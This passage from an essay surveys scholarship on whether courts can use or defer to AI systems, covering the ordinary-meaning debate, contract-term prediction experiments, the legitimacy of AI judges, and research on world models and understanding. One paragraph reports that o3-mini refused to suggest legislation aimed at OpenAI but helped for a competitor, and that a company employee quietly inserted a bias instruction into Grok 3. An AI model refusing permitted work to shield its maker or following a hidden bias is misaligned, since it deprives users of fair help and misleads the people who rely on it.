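In their 2026 article *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein argue that models are not yet fit for this kind of work. They describe a reliability gap, in which small changes to the question, the settings or the model can reverse an answer. They compare a model's answer to a survey with one respondent and improvised questions, from which a court would learn nothing, however striking the reply. Newsom's thirty repetitions don't remove this worry, because he used the same wording every time.

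They also describe an epistemic gap, since a perfectly stable method can still measure the wrong thing. A huge and careful survey of people who eat breakfast cereal would not reveal the temperature of the sun. To show that a model measures legal meaning, someone would need to compare its answers with correct ones, and they argue that no experiment has access to correct answers.

In *Generative Gap Filling*, the law professors Arbel and Hoffman tested how well language models could predict missing contract terms. They had earlier argued that models could help courts read contracts, and Grimmelmann and his co-authors were partly responding to that argument. For their 2026 experiment, Arbel and Hoffman took real contracts and hid a negotiated term, typically one that specified what would happen if a certain event occurred. They gave readers the rest of the contract and a scenario that would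 trigger the hidden term, then asked them to predict it. Ordinary readers were right about half the time, twice the rate expected from guessing. Experienced lawyers were right 59% of the time, and language models 88%.

The models did more than recite standard terms. When Arbel and Hoffman rewrote a contract so that it supported the opposite reading, the predictions changed accordingly, which is hard to explain by memory of the original. When they withheld the contract, accuracy fell. They estimate that about two thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how deals work, and a third from the contract's wording. Models with different training and prompts kept giving the same answer, so the reliability gap seems smaller on this task than on the ones Grimmelman and his colleagues examined. The models also did well on more than a hundred other contracts.

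The 88% may overstate the accuracy a court would get. The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but right only about 60% of the time when the parties had agreed on something idiosyncratic. If half the disputes that reached a court involved idiosyncratic terms, accuracy would be about 80%. The experiment also tests terms that the parties wrote down, while a court fills gaps that they left. Arbel and Hoffman argue that many unwritten terms are just as predictable, except where the parties deliberately left a disagreement open. Cases where neither side thought about the problem are harder, because there may be no intention to recover, only a term they would probably have accepted.

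They propose that courts treat a model's prediction as ordinary evidence, which the other side could contest by running the contract through a different model, rewording the prompt, or showing that the deal was unusual. Newsom gave the parties no such chance, because he asked his questions in chambers and published them with the decision.

Contracts could also include what Arbel and Hoffman call a "Choice of Model" clause, in which the parties choose the model themselves. This would limit the temptation to try model after model until one gives the desired answer. If the parties choose before any dispute arises, neither side knows which model would favour it. The idea is less attractive in a consumer contract, where the company would pick the model, or in a twenty-year lease that outlasts the model. Statutes have no obvious counterpart to such a clause, unless legislatures name models in them.

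The experiment rebuts the claim that these methods can't be tested, at least for terms that somebody once wrote. It can't supply the correct answer for "landscaping", because no hidden text settles what that word covers. Grimmelmann and his colleagues don't rule out progress on such words. They compare AI interpretation with trademark surveys, which courts now accept as evidence of what consumers understand by a name or label.

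### Whether usage can settle what a law means

Newsom is a textualist, meaning he thinks judges should apply the words of a law as ordinary readers would understand them. Textualists often treat how ordinary readers would understand the words as a factual question. In *Against AI Jurisprudence*, Pruss and Allen (2025) argue that it is partly a question of value, so even a perfect survey of usage would not settle it.

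A standard example is a sign that bans vehicles from a park. One dictionary defines a vehicle as a means of carrying something, which covers a baby stroller. Few park visitors would use the word that way, and fewer still would think strollers were the danger the rule was meant to prevent. An interpreter has to decide how much of this context counts before saying what the rule means.

The same problem arose in a real case, *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), in which the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which forbids firing someone because of their sex, protects gay and transgender employees. Justice Neil Gorsuch held that it does, reasoning that an employer who fires a man for being attracted to men, but would have accepted the same trait in a woman, is firing him partly because of his sex. Justice Samuel Alito replied that hardly any American in 1964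 would have read the law that way. Both argued as textualists. A flawless poll from 1964 might have proved Alito right about public opinion, but Gorsuch didn't think public expectations could limit what the words required.

This is a good argument against letting usage decide a case, but it doesn't show that usage is irrelevant, and Newsom claims only that models can supply evidence of it. Even the legal idea of reasonableness, which is about values, depends partly on how people actually react. Arbel (2025), in *The Silicon Reasonable Person*, describes a business student, John Leonard, who tried to claim a fighter jet that a Pepsi commercial had priced at 7,000,000 points. The judge ruled, without testing the assumption, that no reasonable person would have taken the commercial for an offer.

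Arbel compared people with models on questions of negligence, contract and consent, using more than 10,000 simulated judgments. Some models responded to the same features of a case as people did. In judging negligence, for example, both gave more weight to social norms than to economic efficiency, contrary to what the textbooks teach. But the models often weighed the features differently than people did, and Arbel calls the findings preliminary. A judge could use such a result to check her sense of what ordinary people think, but she would still have to decide whether their view should prevail.

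Pruss and Allen's other main objection concerns legitimacy. In a 2020 oral argument, Chief Justice John Roberts asked whether polling a hundred ordinary speakers of English would be the most useful way to settle questions of meaning. Pruss and Allen answer that a judge who let a poll, or a model simulating one, make her decision would be abandoning her job just as if she had flipped a coin. This objection counts against deferring to the model, but it doesn't give judges a reason to ignore the model's output.

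They seem to accept this. They expect judges to use models as flawed evidence, no more definitive than a dictionary, and their absolute ban covers only questions like whether the parent with the stroller broke the rule. Newsom had already conceded questions of that kind. The remaining dispute is mostly about how judges will behave. Pruss and Allen predict "LLM-shopping", in which judges try different models and prompts until they get the answer they want. Newsom replies that judges can already shop for dictionary definitions, and that publishing the questions and answers would make LLM-shopping harder. But publication helps only if the judge also reports the attempts she discarded.

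### Who shapes the answers

Newsom's main argument was that models learn from ordinary people's writing. *Judges Shouldn’t Rely on AI for the Ordinary Meaning of Text* (Curl, Henderson and colleagues, 2025) objects that training a model to be an assistant makes its language less like ordinary people's. Researchers, hired workers and, increasingly, other models produce the material for that training. For instance, some users noticed that ChatGPT used "delve" much more than Americans do. Curl and colleagues trace this to workers in Nigeria and Kenya, where the word is more common in formal English.

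Companies can also alter answers on purpose. Users discovered that Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, had an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said that an employee had added it without asking and that the company had reversed the change. Curl and colleagues asked OpenAI's o3-mini for examples of legislation that could inspire a law aimed at large technology companies like OpenAI, and it refused. When they asked about OpenAI's competitor Anthropic instead, it suggested the European Union's Digital Markets Act. This is an anecdote about an old model, and chance might explain it, but a judge hearing a case involving OpenAI would find it very hard to rule out something similar.

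Newsom foresaw part of this objection. He thought it almost inconceivable that a litigant could plant enough text online to shift a model's answer, and he doubted that a company would corrupt its own product to win one case. As a precaution, he suggested asking several models. His reply is convincing about litigants but less so about developers, since the Grok episode shows that one employee can change a finished product with a line of text. Asking several models would help expose a bias introduced by only one company, but not tendencies that all the companies train into their products.

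Defenders of using AI for legal research often compare a model to a law clerk or a dictionary. Curl and colleagues point out that judges hire and vet their clerks, whereas a commercial model stays under its maker's control. A dictionary defines "landscaping" but doesn't address whether installing a particular trampoline qualifies, and they expect judges to defer more to a model that answers that question directly. They would still let judges use AI to gather historical material about a word, but they object to treating the model itself as the authority on what the word means.

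Their criticism undermines the inference that models trained on ordinary text will reflect ordinary meaning. A defender could drop that inference and compare the models' answers with people's answers directly. Pruss and Allen describe how two legal scholars, Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams, asked GPT to estimate how many people would call a bicycle, an ambulance and other things vehicles. With the right prompt, the estimates came close to the results of an earlier survey. But Engel and McAdams had tried several prompts and settled on one that worked, so some of the agreement came from their choice of prompt. A better test would fix the prompt first, then try it on new words and compare the answers with a new survey.

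Judges are no closer to agreement than the scholars. Curl and colleagues describe *Ross v. United States*, in which the District of Columbia Court of Appeals split three ways over AI. The court rejected ChatGPT as a guide to common knowledge. A concurring judge was hopeful about AI if courts could deal with security and privacy, and the dissenting judge cited ChatGPT's answers to support his position.

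## The case against deferring even to an accurate system

If an AI system were at least as accurate as the judge on every kind of case, their track records alone would give her little reason to override it. Several legal scholars think something would still be missing if such a system decided cases, and one thinks courts should refuse to enforce its decisions.

In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, the legal philosopher John Tasioulas frames the question in a way that favours AI. He considers a proposal to replace appeal judges, who mostly apply the law to settled facts, with AI, and asks only whether this would serve the rule of law as Fuller described it. He sets aside mercy, democratic control and equity (departing from a rule to avoid an injustice its makers didn't foresee), where critics usually expect a machine to do badly. That leaves Fuller's requirement that officials apply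 the rules as announced, which looks like the one a consistent machine could meet best.

Someone has to keep checking that even an accurate system remains accurate. Tasioulas warns that lawyers who no longer decide real cases may lose the skill of judging them, and with it the ability to notice when the system goes wrong.

Tasioulas's main objection is to judging AI only by its outputs, meaning its decisions and their consequences. Volokh's slogan is that the result matters, not the process. Tasioulas answers that people often have reasons to care how a decision is made. Someone choosing a spouse has reason to make the choice herself, even if a parent or a data analyst would choose better. The example shows that process can matter, but it isn't much like a trial, because a litigant doesn't make the decision whether the judge is a human or an AI.

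In the *Laws*, Plato contrasts two kinds of doctor. The slave doctor hurries between patients, prescribes by trial and error and explains nothing. The free doctor investigates the illness, learns from the patient, explains the treatment and gets consent before starting it. Even if both cured the same number of people, most patients would want the free doctor.

### Explainability, answerability and reciprocity

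Tasioulas thinks the rule of law mainly protects rational autonomy, the capacity to step back from one's inclinations, weigh the reasons and act on the result. People can plan their lives around clear, stable rules if officials apply them. He argues that replacing judges with machines would weaken three values connected with this capacity.

Explainability requires a decision to come with reasons that justify it in law. An AI system could fail this requirement because its result has no explanation, because the vendor keeps the explanation secret, or because the explanation is too technical for the people it concerns. The explanation may also describe what produced the result without justifying it. Tasioulas mentions an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies partly by the snow in the picture. It may have been right most of the time, but snow doesn't justify calling an animal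 a wolf. Similarly, software that forecasts patent cases from the names of the judges and law firms may predict who will win, but those names aren't legal reasons for deciding the case either way.

He also asks whether the justification caused the decision. A judge's stated reasons should be the ones that led her to the result. A system might reach the result in some other way and then compose a legal argument for it, and he compares such an argument to fool's gold.

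His chapter grew out of a lecture he gave in 2021, a year before ChatGPT appeared. Language models have since weakened part of this criticism, because they give reasons of at least the right kind in ordinary legal English. The worry about causation remains, because if a model can write a good opinion for either side, its opinion reveals little about why it chose that side.

Answerability depends on commitment. A human judge commits herself to the law as a source of reasons, to deciding according to it, and to the particular ruling she gives. The losing party may think she got it wrong and still value that she considered the case and stood behind the result. Tasioulas argues that an AI system can't be answerable in this way because it can't step back and decide whether to commit itself to anything.

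Defenders of AI judges argue that someone is always responsible, because people design the system, choose its training data and decide to use it. One critic accepts this but thinks it is a different kind of responsibility. The designers answer to everyone the system affects for how it works in general. But none of them decided to evict a particular tenant, so none can answer to her for that decision as a judge could.

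Even an accurate machine judge would lack reciprocity with the people it judges. Reciprocity is the relation between people who guide their conduct by the same law and recognise each other as doing so. A driver works out what the traffic rules require and acts on it, and a human judge uses the same rules to decide whether the driver broke them. In a trial, the parties argue about what the law required and the judge replies. A jury extends this relation to citizens with no legal training. If a machine judged the case, only the driver would treat the law as a reason for doing anything.

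The reciprocity objection adds less to the answerability objection than it seems to, because both rest on the claim that a judge can commit herself to the law and a machine can't. An AI system that could make such commitments would weaken both objections.

### How much these values weigh

Tasioulas thinks answerability and reciprocity are valuable in themselves, but he leaves open how much weight they carry and accepts that better decisions might outweigh them. He also concedes that reciprocity may lose all its value where decisions systematically depart from the law or the law itself is grossly unjust. He wants people to assess each proposal separately, considering the area of law, the values at stake and the resources available. AI might replace judges in some areas and work alongside them in others.

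In the earlier example, keeping the judge instead of the more accurate system means ten more wrong decisions in every hundred cases. The parties in all hundred cases get a person who answers for the result, but the harm falls on the ten who lose when they should have won. When the dispute is over a parking fine, having someone answerable doesn't seem worth the extra errors.

Tasioulas cites the psychologist Mandeep Dhami, who says that offenders she has worked with prefer a human judge to an AI, even knowing that the human might make more errors. Dhami disagrees with them, but Tasioulas thinks they have noticed something real, the respect involved in having another person judge one's conduct and take responsibility for the judgment.

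This kind of respect would be little comfort in another case he describes. Researchers studied US asylum applications that were randomly assigned to judges and found that one judge admitted 5% of applicants and another 88%. An applicant assigned to the first judge does get a human who answers for the decision, but she seems to have little reason to prefer that to a system that applied the asylum rules correctly.

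### Avery's hard problem

In *Introducing the “Hard” Problem of Artificial Legal Intelligence*, Joseph Avery (2026), who teaches business law and psychology, asks whether a machine's decisions would be law in the full sense. Avery borrows a distinction from the philosopher David Chalmers, who separated the "easy" problems of explaining what the mind does from the "hard" problem of explaining why there is any conscious experience. Avery considers bias, accuracy and transparency easy problems of AI in law because people can describe what a solution would look like, even though finding one may take decades.

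Avery's hard problem is whether law that a machine makes, or substantially shapes, can keep the authority of human law even if the machine copies human legal reasoning perfectly. Nobody has this worry about surgery, because if a robot safely removes an appendix, the patient has had an appendectomy. Avery suspects that law may be different because its authority may come partly from the way people make it, but he treats this as an open question.

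To show how two identical things could differ in this way, he imagines two apples. You recognise the first as food. The second looks and tastes the same, but you have no sense that it is edible or worth keeping. He suggests that a reasonable observer might conclude the second isn't an apple, since part of being an apple is to evoke those responses. Most people would probably conclude that something was wrong with themselves, because whether a fruit is an apple depends on the tree it grew on. Money would have been a better example, since two notes from the same printing plate differ in value if shops accept only one of them. Law may depend on acceptance in a similar way.

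One reason Avery gives for the hard problem is that law consists partly of people deliberating together. He traces this idea to Aristotle, who thought a good citizen must be able both to rule and to accept being ruled. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas later argued that legal rules are valid only if everyone they affect could agree to them in a rational discussion. Avery gives the example of a woman who goes to a small-claims court to contest a fine. An AI system processes her statement, applies the rules perfectly and returns a correct written decision. But the hearing was supposed to give her someone who would listen, explain how her arguments counted and take responsibility for the reasons.

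Deliberation matters most when people disagree about what the law should mean. Avery points out that law is full of concepts like justice and democracy, whose meaning people keep working out through argument. If a machine wrote the leading judgments on such concepts, citizens and judges would have less of a part in that argument, however good the judgments were.

The objection has much less force in routine matters. *The Algorithm and the Tribunal* (Meliniotis, 2026) describes an English online service for money claims. When a defendant admits a debt but asks for time to pay, an algorithm sets the instalments, and a dissatisfied party can ask a judge to reconsider. This procedure does not seem to deprive anyone of a valuable discussion.

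### Judging from the first person

Avery's next argument concerns the individual judge and draws on the legal scholar Joshua Davis, who argues that moral judgment requires a conscious, first-person point of view. When legal rules don't settle a case, a judge has to decide which result she can justify and accept that view as her own. Other people can then blame her for it or persuade her to change her mind. Davis thinks a system without a first-person point of view can't make the moral judgments that legitimate legal decisions require.

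This depends on AI systems not being conscious, and Avery mentions that they might be without anyone having realised it. He also considers Daniel Dennett's suggestion that human consciousness is a kind of illusion, in which case machines may not lack anything important. He replies that people at least live inside the illusion, since they treat reasons as their own and accept blame, while AI systems don't yet claim to do so. This reply is weak because a developer could train a model to make that claim.

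Davis also makes an argument that relies less on consciousness: those who impose the law on others should be subject to it themselves. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson similarly argue that in a democracy, whoever passes judgment should be liable to face it in turn. A court could fine or imprison a judge under the rules she applies to others. It could order a company to delete a model, but the model has no home or liberty to lose.

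A judge who knows she could be tried herself may take more care, but if the system is already as accurate as she is, that care gives litigants no advantage in accuracy. The remaining argument is about fairness between judges and the people they judge. Human courts provide that fairness only partly, since a judge who hears asylum claims, for example, will probably never have to make one.

### What experiments have found

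Avery's remaining argument rests on evidence that people respond differently to law when they learn that a machine helped make it. *AI and the Erosion of Law's Moral Authority* (Avery, 2025) reports a survey and two experiments on "law's halo," a phrase from the legal scholar Donald Regan. Avery uses it to mean that law seems to carry moral authority, influences people's own moral views, and shows them what the rest of society thinks.

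One experiment described a dispute over a law on the use of a public park. Participants read that the court had relied on its own deliberation, had used AI for research, or had let AI do the research and draft the opinion before approving it. The text of the ruling was the same in each version. Participants gave the ruling significantly less moral authority when AI had done both the research and the drafting, and they thought it less able to shape moral beliefs and less connected to social norms. The ratings fell by less when AI had done only the research. The pattern was the same in the other experiment, which was about statutes.

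In his 2026 essay, he gives the direction of these effects but not their size, and acknowledges that the studies are few and their samples modest. A more basic problem with the design is that the judges in the comparison version did all the work themselves, so the lower ratings may partly reflect dislike of judges who delegate. People might also think less of a ruling if they learned that a 26-year-old clerk had written it and the judge had merely approved it.

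Flanagan, Almeida and colleagues avoided this problem in *The Rule of Law or the Rule of Robots?* by comparing legal research done by AI with legal research done by people. They surveyed 2,246 people in Kenya, in a sample that matched the population by age, gender and region. Each participant judged four cases. In one, a rule intended to prevent injuries banned riding a bodaboda, a bicycle or motorcycle taxi, in a shopping mall. A man rode one into a mall to stop a violent attack. The court, "guided by legal research performed by" either a legal researcher or a special computer program, decided whether he had broken the rule.

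Participants rated their agreement that the decision was legitimate on a five-point scale. The average was 3.51 with the human researcher and 3.49 with the program. In a Bayesian analysis, the data were about 25 times more likely if the type of assistant made no difference than if it did. The direction of the ruling mattered more, with decisions that followed a rule's purpose averaging 3.59 and those that followed its wording averaging 3.40. Participants slightly preferred human research in only one of the four scenarios, which was about sleeping in a train station.

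This is fairly good evidence that Kenyans don't mind a judge using AI research, although some participants may have paid little attention to the few words about a computer program. It conflicts with Avery's claim that even subordinate uses of AI damage law's halo. The two studies asked different questions in different settings, but Avery's choice of comparison could explain much of the conflict.

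The Kenyan survey provides little evidence about attitudes to AI judges, since the court still made the decision. Flanagan and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Chen and others as an indication that people see machines as less legitimate than human judges for resolving disputed facts. So people may accept AI as an assistant but reject it as a judge.

People's stated trust in a source can also differ from its influence on them. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, Landes, Francis and Everett asked participants about everyday moral dilemmas and then gave them advice. Participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models, but the models persuaded them just as much. The study wasn't about law, but it suggests that a litigant might distrust an AI judge and still find its opinion convincing.

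### Acceptance is not the same as legitimacy

Avery defines legitimacy in terms of perception. On this definition, people who see the law and its officials as fair trust them, obey them and cooperate. Courts have good reason to care about this because they depend on most people complying without being forced. But the fact that people accept a decision doesn't show that they ought to.

A survey of Americans in 1900 would probably have found that they gave the same judicial opinion less authority if a woman had written it. Their attitudes would not have made her opinion any less legally binding. Public approval can also mislead, since many medieval communities accepted trial by ordeal.

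The experiments therefore can't settle the hard problem. Even if law depends on acceptance, as money does, a ruling is still law when people respect it somewhat less. That drop in respect might justify introducing AI slowly and telling the public about it, and it could shrink as people got used to the idea.

Tasioulas's argument is about what people are owed, so a survey can't refute it directly. But he treats the offenders' preference for human judges as a sign that answerability has value. If preferences are evidence, so are the Kenyan results, which suggest that many people don't think legal research has to come from a human.

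### Juries, rationalising judges and consent

Meliniotis takes a stricter position than Tasioulas or Avery. Writing about construction disputes in England, he uses "ChatGPT" to mean any fully autonomous AI system that hears both sides and decides. He argues that English courts shouldn't enforce such a system's decisions even if it became more accurate and consistent than any human tribunal.

He sets two minimum conditions for a decision that the state will enforce. A responsible human author must own the decision and be able to answer for it, and the courts must supervise the process closely enough that they don't simply approve the result without scrutiny. He treats wisdom and empathy as desirable but not required. Even written reasons are optional in private disputes, because parties to an English arbitration can agree to do without them and the courts will generally still enforce the award.

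Juries can convict people of murder without explaining why, which is a difficulty for anyone who insists that legal decisions come with reasons. Tasioulas can defend juries because they bring ordinary citizens into the process, and so provide reciprocity even without an explanation.

Meliniotis is writing about private tribunals, but juries also create a problem for his conditions. Jurors don't usually sign a reasoned verdict or have to defend it afterwards. If they still count as responsible authors, responsibility seems to require little more than that humans made the decision. The condition then comes close to assuming that a judge must be human, which is what he set out to show. Avery warns against this kind of circularity when he declines to define law as an essentially human practice.

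Tasioulas considers the objection, which Volokh also raises, that human judges rationalise too. He replies that human judges can at least do better, and that people can interpret one another because they share a human nature. The capacity to do better is of little use by itself to a litigant whose judge never exercises it. It matters more when institutions act on it, for example when an appeal court criticises a judge's reasoning and she changes how she decides later cases.

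Meliniotis also argues that a single model could bring the same hidden bias to every case, whereas human biases vary from judge to judge and a party can challenge a judge for a conflict of interest. This practical advantage of having many human judges largely disappears if the system is as accurate as the argument assumes.

Two companies that choose an AI arbitrator are exercising their autonomy, so it is less clear that its decision fails to respect them. Meliniotis would enforce a settlement the parties signed after seeing a system's proposal, but not an advance promise to accept whatever the system decided. Yet English courts enforce such a promise when the arbitrator is a person who gives no reasons, so Meliniotis's distinction again depends on human authorship. Consent is a weaker defence of AI arbitration when a tenant or an employee had no real choice about the clause.

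### When the alternative is waiting

Delay may be the hardest problem for critics of AI judges. Tasioulas cites backlogs of 30 million cases in India and 100 million in Brazil, and Flanagan and colleagues put Kenya's at 500,000. Someone who waits years for a hearing in the meantime gets no explanation, no accountable judge and no reply to her arguments. If AI could decide her case next month, the fair comparison is with a human judge after years of waiting.

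Critics could answer that AI should help judges work faster, which would reduce delay and keep a person responsible. Tasioulas thinks such arrangements are worth exploring, but Meliniotis considers them more dangerous than full automation. In the construction cases he describes, an adjudicator typically has 28 days to decide and may receive hundreds of pages of submissions and exhibits. If an AI system summarises them and picks out the issues, it has already influenced which delays and notices seem important. He fears the adjudicator will gradually turn from the author of the decision into its editor, and then merely its publisher. Once tribunals measure their own quality by agreement with the machine, they will struggle to explain why a human should still sign the decision.

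He would therefore allow AI to do clerical work and, at most, to help word conclusions the adjudicator has already reached. He would not let it summarise submissions, identify issues or weigh evidence. This rule would give up most of the time savings. Applied to people, it would also stop law clerks from summarising cases for judges.

Meliniotis points out that an adjudicator can't ask a friend for a view on the case without telling the parties and letting them respond. This is a good argument for disclosing the use of AI, but it doesn't make a ban necessary. The American Arbitration Association asks parties to confirm that its AI arbitrator has summarised their submissions accurately. Meliniotis doubts this safeguard will last, because opponents in a dispute seldom agree on anything and institutions will be under pressure to save time.

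## Whether fluent output shows that a system understands

The short argument for deferring to an AI system starts with the claim that, because its output is fluent, it understands the law and the facts. People who debate this claim often mean different things by "understanding". Some mean reliable performance, so that a system understands leases if it answers questions about them correctly across varied cases, including unfamiliar ones. Others mean that the system has an internal model of how the relevant part of the world works and uses it to reach its answers. Still others mean conscious grasp, where words mean something to the system as they do to a person reading them.

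An invented eviction case shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a court applies the rule that a landlord who accepts rent, knowing the tenant has broken the lease, can't later evict him for that breach. A tenant knocks down a wall without permission. A neighbour's letter about it reaches the landlord's house on 1 March, her bank receives the rent on 3 March, and in April she asks the court to evict him. On those facts, a landlord would normally lose. But a medical record near the back of the file shows she was in a coma from 27 February to 10 March. She read the letter when she got home and returned the March rent the same day.

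Suppose an AI system states the rule correctly, including the word "knowing", and then has to decide the case. If it understands only in the sense of performing reliably, it should do about as well on this case as it did on similar cases in testing. But if nobody tested it on unusual facts about what a landlord knew, those results give little basis for predicting how it will do.

We can predict more if the system has an internal model of people and letters. It should work out that the landlord couldn't read her post while in a coma, so she didn't know about the wall when the rent arrived. If someone edits the file so that she was at home and read the letter on 1 March, the system should switch to the tenant's side. If someone changes only the hospital's name, its answer should stay the same.

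Conscious understanding doesn't predict any of this. A program without consciousness might find a page at the back of a file that a conscious judge misses.

### Searle's Chinese room

The best-known argument that programs can't understand meaning applies even to programs that make no mistakes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, the philosopher John Searle published it in 1980 in response to claims that some programs of the time literally understood stories. He imagined himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and a book of instructions in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He follows the instructions to pass out correct answers, and the people outside suppose that someone in the room speaks Chinese, though he doesn't understand a word of it.

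Searle argued against the view that some program would make anything that ran it understand Chinese. He said that he could run any such program himself and still not understand Chinese. He argued that a computer running the program has nothing he would lack, since it too handles symbols only by their shape.

The most common answer, the systems reply, is that the man doesn't understand Chinese but the whole system does, and he is only one part of it, along with the instructions and the stored symbols. Searle responded that the man could memorise the instructions and symbols and leave the room. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

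Some critics think this response overlooks the possibility of a second mind. If someone asked the room in Chinese how tall it was or what it had eaten for breakfast, the answers wouldn't describe Searle. If anything understood the questions, it would be something other than him, so his ignorance of Chinese is poor evidence that nothing did. This seems right, but it only rebuts Searle's argument and gives no reason to think a second mind exists.

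Brinz (2025), in *The Flashcard Sorter*, asks whether Searle's argument applies to language models, since Searle had in mind programs that follow hand-written rules for symbols, while language models work on lists of numbers and learn to map inputs to outputs. The difference probably matters less than it seems to, because a trained model still runs as a series of calculations, which a person with enough time could do on paper without learning what the text was about.

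Searle stipulates that the answers in his thought experiment are correct, which is the important feature for a court. A litigant who passed the eviction case under the door would get the ruling a competent Chinese-speaking lawyer would give, one that took the coma into account. So even if Searle is right, his argument gives a judge no reason to expect errors. The argument would matter to someone who thinks, like Joshua Davis, that judging requires a first-person point of view.

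### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020) argue in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on form can't learn meaning, however much text it gets. They use "form" for anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, and "meaning" for the relation between expressions and the intents that people use them to communicate. On their account, understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. A collection of text doesn't contain these intents, which concern things outside language, such as windows and bank accounts.

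In Bender and Koller's illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and message each other through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict how B will reply to A. It then cuts the cable and poses as B. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus says "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to reply that way to similarly worded messages. A may well be satisfied, because she supplies the meaning herself. Then a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks for help. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what sticks or bears are.

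Bender and Koller sent a version of the bear message to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears. This doesn't refute the octopus argument, because people have written a lot about bears, and Bender and Koller expect failures when someone needs to say something really new. But anyone who relies on the argument today has to show that current systems fail in such cases.

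Their conclusion also applies only to "language models", by which they mean systems trained only to predict strings of text. They accept that a system could learn some meaning from photographs paired with text, from data that labels how sentences relate, or from code that includes tests of what the code should do. Developers now train commercial models on images, human ratings and problems with checkable solutions, so the strict argument doesn't apply to most products a court could buy.

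The main reply is that the form of text is more informative than claimed. People write about the world, so their text contains information about how the world works, and a system may have to reconstruct some of that information to predict the text well. Bender and Koller, however, call it hopeless to reconstruct people's intents from form alone.

Some translation systems learn from separate collections of text in two languages, without any example translations. Bender and Koller write that if these systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, and on their view it would follow that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. A defender of AI judges could make the same argument about evictions. If a system decided eviction cases correctly without understanding them in Bender and Koller's sense, then deciding them didn't require that kind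 of understanding.

"Climbing towards NLU: On Meaning, Form, and Understanding in the Age of Data" imagines an octopus that learns to imitate people's messages without ever seeing the things they describe. The paper argues that the octopus would not know what words such as "coconut" refer to. This argument applies only partly to law. Statutes and leases are themselves text, so a system trained on text has direct access to them. Comas and unopened letters, which can also matter in a legal case, are more like the coconuts, because the system has only descriptions of them.

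### Othello boards and taxi routes

Researchers have tested the main reply in simple settings whose rules they fully know. One is Othello, a board game on an eight-by-eight grid in which players trap and flip each other's discs. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a small language model trained on sequences of moves only to predict the next legal move. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move (*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, 2023). The researchers gave it no rules and no picture of the board.

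They then trained a second, simpler program, called a probe, to read the position of the discs from the numbers inside the model, and it succeeded. Because a probe might pick up a pattern that the model never uses, they also changed those numbers to represent a different position. The model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. This is good evidence that next-token training can produce an internal model of something the text never describes.

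Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the Othello work with seven language models, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the Othello board without supervision, and the features were very similar across models.

Vafa, Chen and colleagues argue in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) that standard tests can make generative models look much better than they are. Their simplest example is a version of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 spaces high, where the players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without any information about the board, almost never makes an illegal move, because a move is illegal only if its column is full. Each column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000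 discs, so no column is full in (1000/1001)⁷, or about 99.3%, of the possible positions.

They therefore propose two other measures, compression and distinction. Compression tests whether the model allows exactly the same continuations after two sequences of moves that lead to the same position. Distinction tests whether, when the sequences lead to different positions, the model recognises which later moves are legal in one but not the other. A mistake can appear only several moves later.

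Vafa and colleagues trained models on turn-by-turn directions between the start and end points of taxi rides in Manhattan, a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. The models' next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time, and they usually found the shortest route. But when the researchers reconstructed the map that the directions implied, it had streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. The models' route planning broke down when the researchers introduced detours. Models trained on Othello and on logic puzzles also did well on some tasks without recovering the underlying rules.

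Both sets of findings can be true, because a model can represent the board well enough for most purposes while parts of its representation don't fit together. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites one analysis that found Othello-GPT's model of the game to be fragmented. It also points out a weakness in Vafa and colleagues' measures, which depend on a sensitive threshold for how probable a move must be for the model to count as allowing it.

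These were mostly small models that researchers trained on a single kind of data, so we can't infer from their failures how often a commercial model would fail. The detours are still a useful warning about legal testing. The case of the landlord in a coma and the case of the landlord who read her letter involve the same lease, dates and rent payment. A system that didn't distinguish between them would handle both properly until the ruling depended on what the landlord knew.

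### Correct definitions, failed applications

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar gap in commercial and open models. Exams can test people's understanding of a subject with only a few questions because people misunderstand things in predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a good question will expose the mistake. If a model can misunderstand a concept in ways that no person would, it may pass the exam without understanding the concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages.

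Researchers asked seven AI models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. The researchers then tested whether the models could use the concepts they had defined correctly. The models misclassified just over a quarter of examples, where guessing would misclassify half. They failed 40% of the tasks that required producing an example, and the same share of those that required editing one.

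In another test, a model produced an example of a concept (or a deliberate non-example) and later had to say which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about a third of these trials. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which write out long intermediate steps, did so in about 2%. But DeepSeek-R1 failed 52% of the editing tasks, so its consistency on this test didn't mean it could apply the concepts.

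The weakest part of the study is the comparison with people, because Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give the same tasks to a human group. They assume that a person who can define a concept clearly can also use it, which anyone who has marked law exams has reason to doubt. They partly address this with a stricter test, which counted a model as understanding a concept only if it had also classified several examples correctly. Performance on ten further questions then improved only modestly.

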